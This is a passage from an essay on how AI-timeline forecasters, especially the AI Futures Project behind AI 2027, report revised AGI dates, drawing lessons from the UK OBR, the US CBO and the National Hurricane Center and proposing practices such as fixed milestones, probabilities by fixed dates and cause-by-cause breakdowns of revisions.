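Kreps and Kriner's results give this fear some support, since criticism of particular COVID-19 models reduced support for science in general. The snow experiments give it less. Burgeno and Joslyn had each invented weather service issue six forecasts in a row and tested whether trust grew or declined over the series. They found a clear effect in only one of eight cases in their first experiment and none in the later ones, so a changed forecast usually did no lasting harm even to trust in the service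 that issued it. But the students had no reason to think of the weather services as a movement. When Sacks writes of "the Doomer narratives", he treats people with very different dates as if they had made a single prediction, the confusion that Toner and Krueger feared.

Kokotajlo called the officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest" and said such critics had been foreseen. He had a point about the posts, because no deadline had passed. But foreseeing a criticism doesn't answer it, and an official who already felt misled was unlikely to trust him more after reading that reply.

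Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote *Human Compatible*, gave a different answer. The case for AI safety, he said, "isn't about imminence". Toner similarly argued that AGI would matter enormously, and that many people should be working on it, even if it were only possible sometime in the next thirty years. She also noted that expected dates have moved closer during the ChatGPT era, from many decades away to between a few years and twenty.

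Russell is right about the central argument. If people can't control machines that are more capable than they are, building such machines is dangerous in any year. But some conclusions depend on the date. A government that expects AGI in 2050 can fund research and wait for better evidence, while one that expects it in 2027 has to consider emergency measures at once. Russell's answer is more convincing from him than it would be from someone who put a year in the title of their work. Anyone who used an early date to argue for emergency measures can't use his answer when the date moves later, at least for that part of the argument.

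### What anyone could measure by late 2026

AI 2027 drew public criticism of its forecasters, but the criticism doesn't show how many people trusted them less afterwards, or whether those people had trusted them before.

No poll seems to have measured public trust in AI forecasters before and after the 2025 revisions. Policy changes are a poor substitute because nobody can isolate the effect of a revised forecast on them. Kokotajlo said in the MIT Technology Review interviews that AI policy seemed to be getting worse, but California passed its AI safety law, SB 53, over the same period. Governments were also responding to lobbying, competition with China and talk of an investment bubble.

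AI 2027's authors seem to have kept their standing among people who follow AI closely. Todd praised the forecast's accuracy, and Patel worked with one of its authors. But both already took short timelines seriously enough to study them, and both were writing after a year of unexpectedly fast progress. The officials and newspaper readers who lost patience in 2025 may never have seen the later dates.

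The return to 2027 could raise or lower trust in the group. It weakens the claim that events had refuted the forecast, and people may admire a forecaster who follows the evidence to an earlier date as well as a later one. But it is also one more change, and a casual reader might conclude that the group will say anything. The snow and sea-level experiments can't settle this, because participants saw only two forecasts of each outcome and so never saw a forecast change and then change back.

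An experiment could measure how much trust forecasters lose when they revise a date. Researchers could show people the April 2025 forecast and then randomly assign them to see it unchanged, moved later, or moved later and back again. They could give some people only a year and others a probability, and then ask everyone how much they trusted these forecasters and AI safety researchers in general. The smallest effect in the snow experiments was 0.14 points on a six-point scale. Detecting a loss that small four times out of five would take about 600 people per group, which is affordable for an online study.

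Running it before the end of 2027 would be especially useful, because the AI 2027 authors have not yet had a forecast fail, which did the most damage to credibility in the snow experiments. If their main milestones don't arrive by then, researchers with an earlier measurement could distinguish the damage done by the failed date from the damage already done by changing it. They could also measure the credibility of the sceptics. If the milestones do arrive, Sacks and Krishnan will have declared a correct forecast wrong two years early, and nobody has measured how much credibility they would lose for that either.

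## How to report a changed date

Budget offices and weather services routinely revise public forecasts that people use to set taxes or decide whether to leave their homes. AI forecasters could copy some of the ways these agencies report changes, but one of the agencies' habits suits storm forecasts better than AI forecasts.

### How budget forecasters explain a revision

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the UK government's official economic and budget forecasts, usually twice a year. Its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecast more government borrowing than the OBR had expected in March, and divided the change by cause. Before counting any new policies, higher interest rates and inflation would add an average of £11 billion a year to borrowing. The new policies would directly add £8 billion in 2026–27 but cut borrowing by £12 billion in 2031–32. Their effects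 on the economy would add about another £2 billion a year.

This split helps voters separate bad luck from the government's choices. The split is credible partly because the OBR finishes its forecast without new policies before it sees the final policies. It sent that forecast to the chancellor on 18 September and then made no material changes except to add the policies. Otherwise, a forecaster who disliked the final total could keep adjusting the underlying forecast until the total looked better.

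The OBR also gives the probability that the government will meet its main target of covering day-to-day spending from revenue in 2029–30. Between the 2025 and 2026 budgets, the expected margin fell by almost a third, from £22 billion to £15 billion, but the probability fell only from 59% to 56%, because the uncertainty is much larger than either margin. The OBR also reports how much its forecasts tend to change. Since the pandemic, its average revision to borrowing in the third year of a forecast, before new policies, has been £18 billion, which could eliminate the margin.

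In November 2022, the OBR expected borrowing to fall to about 2% of GDP in 2027–28, and it now expects this in 2029–30. It attributes the delay to unexpected shocks, weak growth and governments' decisions to postpone reducing borrowing. It plots its successive forecasts on one graph, using the same GDP figures for all of them, so readers can see the whole delay at once.

The law requires the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examined forecasts for 2024–25 made one, two and five years earlier. The one-year forecast put borrowing at £87 billion, but the actual figure was £152 billion. The OBR separates shocks that nobody could have predicted from misses that better methods might have prevented. It uses "error" to mean a mistake it would have fixed before publication had anyone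 noticed.

For the five-year test, though, the OBR scored a scenario from July 2020 instead of its official forecast from March 2020, made before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. It explained the swap, and forecasters can probably learn more from the scenario, but the swap makes the score lenient. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it dropped some of AI 2027's older predictions from its August 2026 grading. In both cases, the forecaster could publish two scores, one with the excluded predictions and one without.

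The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does similar work for the US Congress. In February, CBO (2026) projected total deficits for 2026–2035 that were $1.4 trillion higher than it had projected in January 2025. It sorts such changes into three categories, which can reveal much larger changes that partly cancel out in the total. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *National Debt Outlook Gets Worse as Interest Costs Exceed $1 Trillion Annually*, legislative changes added $3.4 trillion, economic changes added $0.7 trillion and technical changes subtracted $2.7 trillion. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026) divides the legislative changes into $4.9 trillion of lost revenue and $0.7 trillion of extra interest, partly offset by $2.2 trillion of lower spending.

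"Technical" is a poor label here because most readers would take it to mean that CBO had improved its methods, when the category mainly contains revenue from new tariffs. CBO's summary avoids the confusion by naming the tariffs and giving their effect, a $3 trillion reduction in deficits. AI forecasters who attribute a new date to a "model update" risk the same misunderstanding, since the phrase could mean a better theory, a new measurement or a fixed bug.

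CBO also dates its corrections. It posted four between 26 February and 25 March 2026 and said each time which file it had replaced. On 4 March, for example, it added that no number in the report had changed.

### Why hurricane forecasts move in small steps

The US National Hurricane Center issues a new official forecast of each storm's position and strength every six hours (National Hurricane Center, 2026). It also publishes annual reports on its accuracy and keeps a database of its errors. But it deliberately limits how much each forecast differs from the last. In training slides, the center told forecasters to treat the previous official forecast as a strong constraint and normally to change it in small increments (National Hurricane Center, 2012). It warned that a big change can damage credibility if the next forecast has to go back to the original, a pattern it called "windshield wipering".

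The practice has lasted. Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Improved “First-Guess” Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* that official forecasts must keep continuity from one to the next, while developers of computer models often care only about accuracy. Zelinsky and colleagues also reported that the official forecasts were at least as accurate as the best models.

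Some of this caution is good updating. If a computer model's predicted track jumps around from run to run, one run is weak evidence, and a forecaster may be right to move only a little. But if the forecaster already believes the new track and publishes only part of the change, people in the storm's path get a forecast that its own author thinks is wrong.

The delay would be much longer for AI. Suppose a forecaster's median moves from January 2030 to January 2028, and they publish half of the remaining change each time. Their next four published medians would be January 2029, July 2028, April 2028 and mid-February 2028. The Hurricane Center would issue four forecasts in 18 hours, but a forecaster who publishes quarterly would need nine months. Meanwhile, readers would see repeated moves in the same direction and, if they behaved like the people in the sea-level experiments, would expect more.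 The revisions would also fail Nordhaus's test for efficiency.

A forecaster who thinks the evidence may well reverse should change their mind less in the first place. Once they have allowed for that, they should publish the whole change instead of smoothing it, even though reversals can do harm. For example, a government that reorganised its policy around 2028 might not listen when the date went back to 2030.

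### Fan charts and scenarios

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which he thought got little attention from the public, and to publish scenarios alongside its central forecast.

A scenario in this sense answers a what-if question. The OBR, which still uses fan charts, calculated that borrowing in 2027–28 could be £17 billion above its central forecast if energy prices rose further and stayed high, or £12 billion below it if they followed a lower path. Energy prices had already risen since August, when the OBR took the market prices for its forecast, so readers could immediately work out which way the next forecast was likely to move and why.

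Kokotajlo did something similar in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement of its new model. His main forecast assumed that AI's time horizon would grow faster than exponentially. He wrote that if growth were steadily exponential and his other inputs stayed the same, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2034, five years later than in his main forecast. With a doubling time of about four months, which recent data suggested, even exponential growth would put it in 2030. Readers therefore knew that METR's next measurements could move his date by years.

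For AI, though, scenarios can't replace probabilities. The Bank of England's readers would see its scenarios next to a central forecast, but AI 2027 was a scenario that many people took for the forecast. The AI Futures Project later worked on a second scenario, "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median, and hoped eventually to display several. That could have kept people from treating any single year as the group's forecast, but the next big scenario it published was *AI 2040*, and 2040 was nobody's median.

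A fan chart's smooth shading can also make the range of an AGI forecast look better founded than it is. The OBR bases the width of its inflation and growth fans on its past forecasting errors. Nobody has a record of such errors for AGI, so the width of an AGI fan is the forecaster's own judgement.

### What AI forecasters should copy

These examples, together with the trouble over AI 2027, suggest six practices:

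- Keep the milestone fixed, or report dates for the old and new milestones side by side. Otherwise a new definition can create a change in the date or hide one.
- Compare the same statistic both times, so that nobody mistakes the gap between a mode and a median for a change of mind.
- Give probabilities by fixed dates as well as a median. A median can stay still while the chance of a very early arrival halves.
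- Divide the change among new evidence, changes to the model, corrected errors and the passing of time. New evidence tells readers something about AI, while a corrected error tells them how far to trust the forecaster.
- Keep old forecasts where people can find them, and score them. A forecaster who replaces old numbers can't be held to them.
- Revise on a schedule, with exceptions for major news. If forecasters choose their moments, readers can't tell whether silence means that nothing has changed.

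Dividing the change among its causes takes the most work. The passage of time should come first because its effect is the easiest to isolate. That effect is how much later the old forecast's median becomes once you account for the milestone not having arrived yet. Any further change must come from the other causes.

Those causes can interact. Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. The shorter horizon removes about 1.6 doublings. If the three-year horizon was 12 doublings away, then, ignoring the rest of his model, the wait falls from 12 × 5.5 = 66 months to 10.4 × 4 = 41.6 months, a reduction of 24.4 months. How much of that reduction each change accounts for depends on which one the forecaster applies first.

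| Cause | Doubling time changed first | Required horizon changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Faster doubling | 18.0 months | 15.6 months |
| Lower required horizon | 6.4 months | 8.8 months |
| Total | 24.4 months | 24.4 months |

Either order is acceptable. The forecaster can state which one they used, or average the two, which gives 16.8 months for the measured trend and 7.6 months for Kokotajlo's change of mind about the threshold. Rounded figures would do, because a reader mainly needs to know that the trend mattered about twice as much.

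### The AI Futures Project's quiet update

The AI Futures Project initially handled its changed dates badly. In the spring of 2025 it revised the timelines forecast it had published with AI 2027 and didn't announce the change. The median dates for a superhuman coder, which had been 2027 and 2028 with Lifland's inputs, became 2029 and 2030. In June, replying to titotal's critique, Lifland apologised for "quietly updating" the forecast and said the group aimed to announce the new version soon.

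Lifland also said Kokotajlo had not yet reviewed the new version in depth or included it in his overall view. So for a while, the group's published model had later dates that its best-known forecaster had neither accepted nor rejected. Nothing suggests anyone meant to hide the revision, which moved the dates in the direction the group's critics wanted. But someone who quoted the original medians could have been accused of misquoting them, and a dated note at the top of the page would have prevented that.

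The group's reporting has since improved a great deal. When it corrected two charts in its December 2025 announcement, it put the date of the edit next to each and said which way the forecast had moved. Tables in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 notice separated the authors' beliefs from their models' outputs, and modal years from medians. Each forecast now has its own dated page on the group's website, where readers can overlay one distribution on another.

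The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also gave each author's 80% range for the arrival of the Automated Coder, which was January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead. Their latest plausible dates are almost twenty years apart, although their earliest are the same and their medians, November 2027 and January 2029, differ by only 14 months. Halstead also gave probabilities by fixed dates. The model had put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80% because the model seemed too confident.

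In April the AI Futures Project said it was tentatively planning quarterly updates. It published the next one in mid-August, four and a half months later, because it had been busy with *AI 2040* and other work. The following update came less than three months after that, hurried out because METR's report seemed urgent. Such an exception is reasonable. The OBR also reserves the right to reopen a finished forecast in exceptional circumstances, but it says so in advance and describes what would qualify. The AI Futures Project could adopt a similar rule, such as publishing early if any author's median moves by more than a year.

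The group still falls short in dividing its changes by cause. Its December breakdown of the five-year shift was excellent, but it covered the model's forecast with Lifland's inputs, not what he or Kokotajlo believed. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed four main reasons for moving their dates earlier without saying how many months each contributed. In August they listed new methods, changed inputs and a correction to an approximation that had been making the model's dates too early, again without saying how much each mattered. They said their timelines hadn't changed much overall, but as with CBO's totals, that could be the net result of larger changes that cancelled out.

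The November update has a smaller flaw. Lifland and colleagues opened with the August figure for Kokotajlo alone to show how far they had moved, although he was the most bullish and the others had moved further. A line for each author would have shown this.

The authors also tried to keep their own expectations from influencing their August forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says they tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing their inputs, much as the OBR finishes its underlying forecast before it sees the final policies. They also disclosed one exception, as few forecasters do: Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift method before setting his inputs for it.

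### Greenblatt's account of 2025

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) is a good short example of how to report a revision. It keeps one milestone, the full automation of AI research and development, and gives its probability by two fixed dates. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the probability at about 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, he lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%.

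Reporting only the median would have hidden most of this change. Greenblatt's median had been the start of 2033. If his probability keeps rising after that date at 7.5 points a year, the average rate he implied for 2029 to 2033, his new median is only about eight months later. Yet his probability of automation within a few years, which matters most to anyone making emergency plans, had fallen by two-fifths.

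He also set out his reasoning so that readers could disagree with a particular step. He had thought that AI might progress very fast in 2025, but it had progressed only somewhat faster than before. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, and he expected it to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, it would be four years before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He gave a 25% chance of AI reaching that point by the start of 2028, which would require the time horizon to double every 96 days. He thought AI would probably need more than another year after that to automate research engineering, and some months more to automate the rest of AI research.

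Greenblatt included an argument against his own revision. Steady, fairly fast growth made him more confident that the trend would last, which should raise the probability for 2033, but he gave this less weight than the absence of the very fast progress he had thought plausible. His main disagreement with Kokotajlo was over the chance that time horizons would start growing much faster before AI could do month-long tasks. Greenblatt put it at 10% or 15% and thought Kokotajlo's figure was more like 35%.

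Greenblatt gave his earlier probabilities as what he "was thinking" at the start of the year and didn't link them to a forecast from that time, so readers have to trust his memory. He also didn't say how much of the ten-point drop came from each reason. One commenter asked whether he was reacting too strongly to a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. He could have answered that question by separating the effect of GPT-5 from the effect of the year's trend.

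Forecasters also need to say how much of a change comes from other people's opinions. In August 2026 Kokotajlo calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff that the coding speed-up from AI, measured as uplift minus 1, was doubling about every three and a half months. He used a doubling time of five months in his forecast, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. A forecaster in the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, usually publishes probabilities closer to the view they held before deferring to anyone, so that people don't end up deferring to one another in a circle. Either approach works if forecasters tell readers which one they used.

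The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about AI and fixes its definition of AGI in advance. If the panel's median moves, readers don't have to wonder whether the organisers changed the milestone, as they do with the AI Futures Project's long record of AGI medians. But if some experts leave the panel and others join, the median can move without anyone changing their mind, so the fairest comparison uses only those who answered both times.

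A fixed definition can also become outdated, as "AGI" has to some extent. The panel's organisers could then add a new question and keep asking the old one, as the AI Futures Project did with its coding milestones.

AGI timelines are hard to score because AGI hasn't arrived. Forecasters can score their shorter-term predictions, but these test only part of a timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher benchmark scores. But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect the same scores and still have a much later date because they think benchmarks are weaker evidence of general ability. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. Accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle which of them is right about AGI, so forecasters who publish a scorecard should say which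 part of the argument it tests.

### A notice for January 2026

The AI Futures Project could have announced its January 2026 revision in about 120 words, as follows. This version uses only figures the group had published, and square brackets mark what is missing.

> Between April 2025 and 27 January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are personal forecasts, not model outputs, and they aren't comparable with the 2027 in AI 2027's title, which was a most likely year rather than a median. Kokotajlo gives a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, but his April 2025 figure and Lifland's estimate are missing. The chances of AGI by the end of 2027, then and now, are also missing. Better modelling changed these forecasts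 more than new evidence did, but we don't have the number of months due to evidence, modelling, corrected errors and passing time. The next update is due on [date missing].

The AI Futures Project could easily have filled some of the gaps. It published a graph of Kokotajlo's whole distribution in the same notice, so it had his January probability for the end of 2027. His April 2025 probability is harder to recover. Mowshowitz reported it as about 40%, but a notice should give the forecaster's own figure.

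The lack of a breakdown by cause is a bigger problem. The December breakdown doesn't fill this gap, because it explains a five-year shift in a model's date for superhuman coding, whereas Lifland's own date for AGI moved by three and a half years. He would have had to estimate how much each change in the model affected his belief. Even a rough answer, such as "about two-thirds modelling", would have been enough to show readers that AI had not suddenly slowed down.

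Lifland's old median also needs a footnote, because it was a much cruder estimate than his January median for the same milestone. He got 2031 by adding a year to his 2030 date for a superhuman coder, whereas the January figure came from adjusting a model that goes all the way to AGI.

### Objections to detailed notices

Newspapers may still ignore the detail, as the Irish Examiner did when it compared the new dates with 2027. No notice can prevent this, but forecasters can choose which comparison to put first. If the December announcement had opened with the change in each author's median instead of the change in the model, a reporter in a hurry would have had an accurate number to copy. The notice above gives the two medians in its third sentence for the same reason.

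Forecasters seeking corrections can write directly to the reporters and their editors, not just to each newspaper's general contact address. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's notice gave the group this advice.

Others may worry that frequent updates add noise, since forecasters' stated views shift even when nothing has happened. In the comments on the April 2026 update from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a forecaster who appears to be Greenblatt placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he decided that he was close to Lifland on both milestones and said that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

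If each published median contains a random error with a standard deviation of six months, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about eight and a half months. A forecaster whose median moves by five months may therefore have learned nothing. Publishing less often would reduce the number of meaningless moves, but it would also delay real news, and there was a lot of that in 2026.

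It's better to keep the schedule and tell readers how large an ordinary revision is, as the OBR does. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* came close to this. Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their coding dates earlier by about half a year, and the post began by saying that their timelines hadn't changed much. That was a sensible description of a small change, and it seems to have drawn no headlines.

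The most basic objection is that forecasters shouldn't publish dates at all. Yudkowsky dislikes the trading of timelines. One reader of the January notice was more interested in the reasons for a revision than in the revised dates, and asked the authors to describe their "cruxes of disagreement" with their past selves, meaning the facts or ways of thinking that had changed. One author called this fair enough and pointed to the reasoning in the group's other posts.

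Reasons are often more useful than dates, and Greenblatt's account would be worth reading even without its four probabilities. But reasons alone don't show how much the forecaster thinks they matter. A forecaster who writes "Progress was slower than I expected" might have lowered a probability from 25% to 24% or from 25% to 5%, and a government should respond differently to each.

AI forecasters can do without a headline date. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility has to produce what it calls "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes" because the law requires it to judge whether the government will meet its targets, but AI forecasters have no such legal duty. They could publish only the probabilities of reaching a milestone by dates that matter to someone's decision, such as the end of a president's term or the opening of a new data centre. Journalists would probably work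 out a median anyway, but they would start from numbers that show the uncertainty, and the forecaster would not have to defend one particular year.
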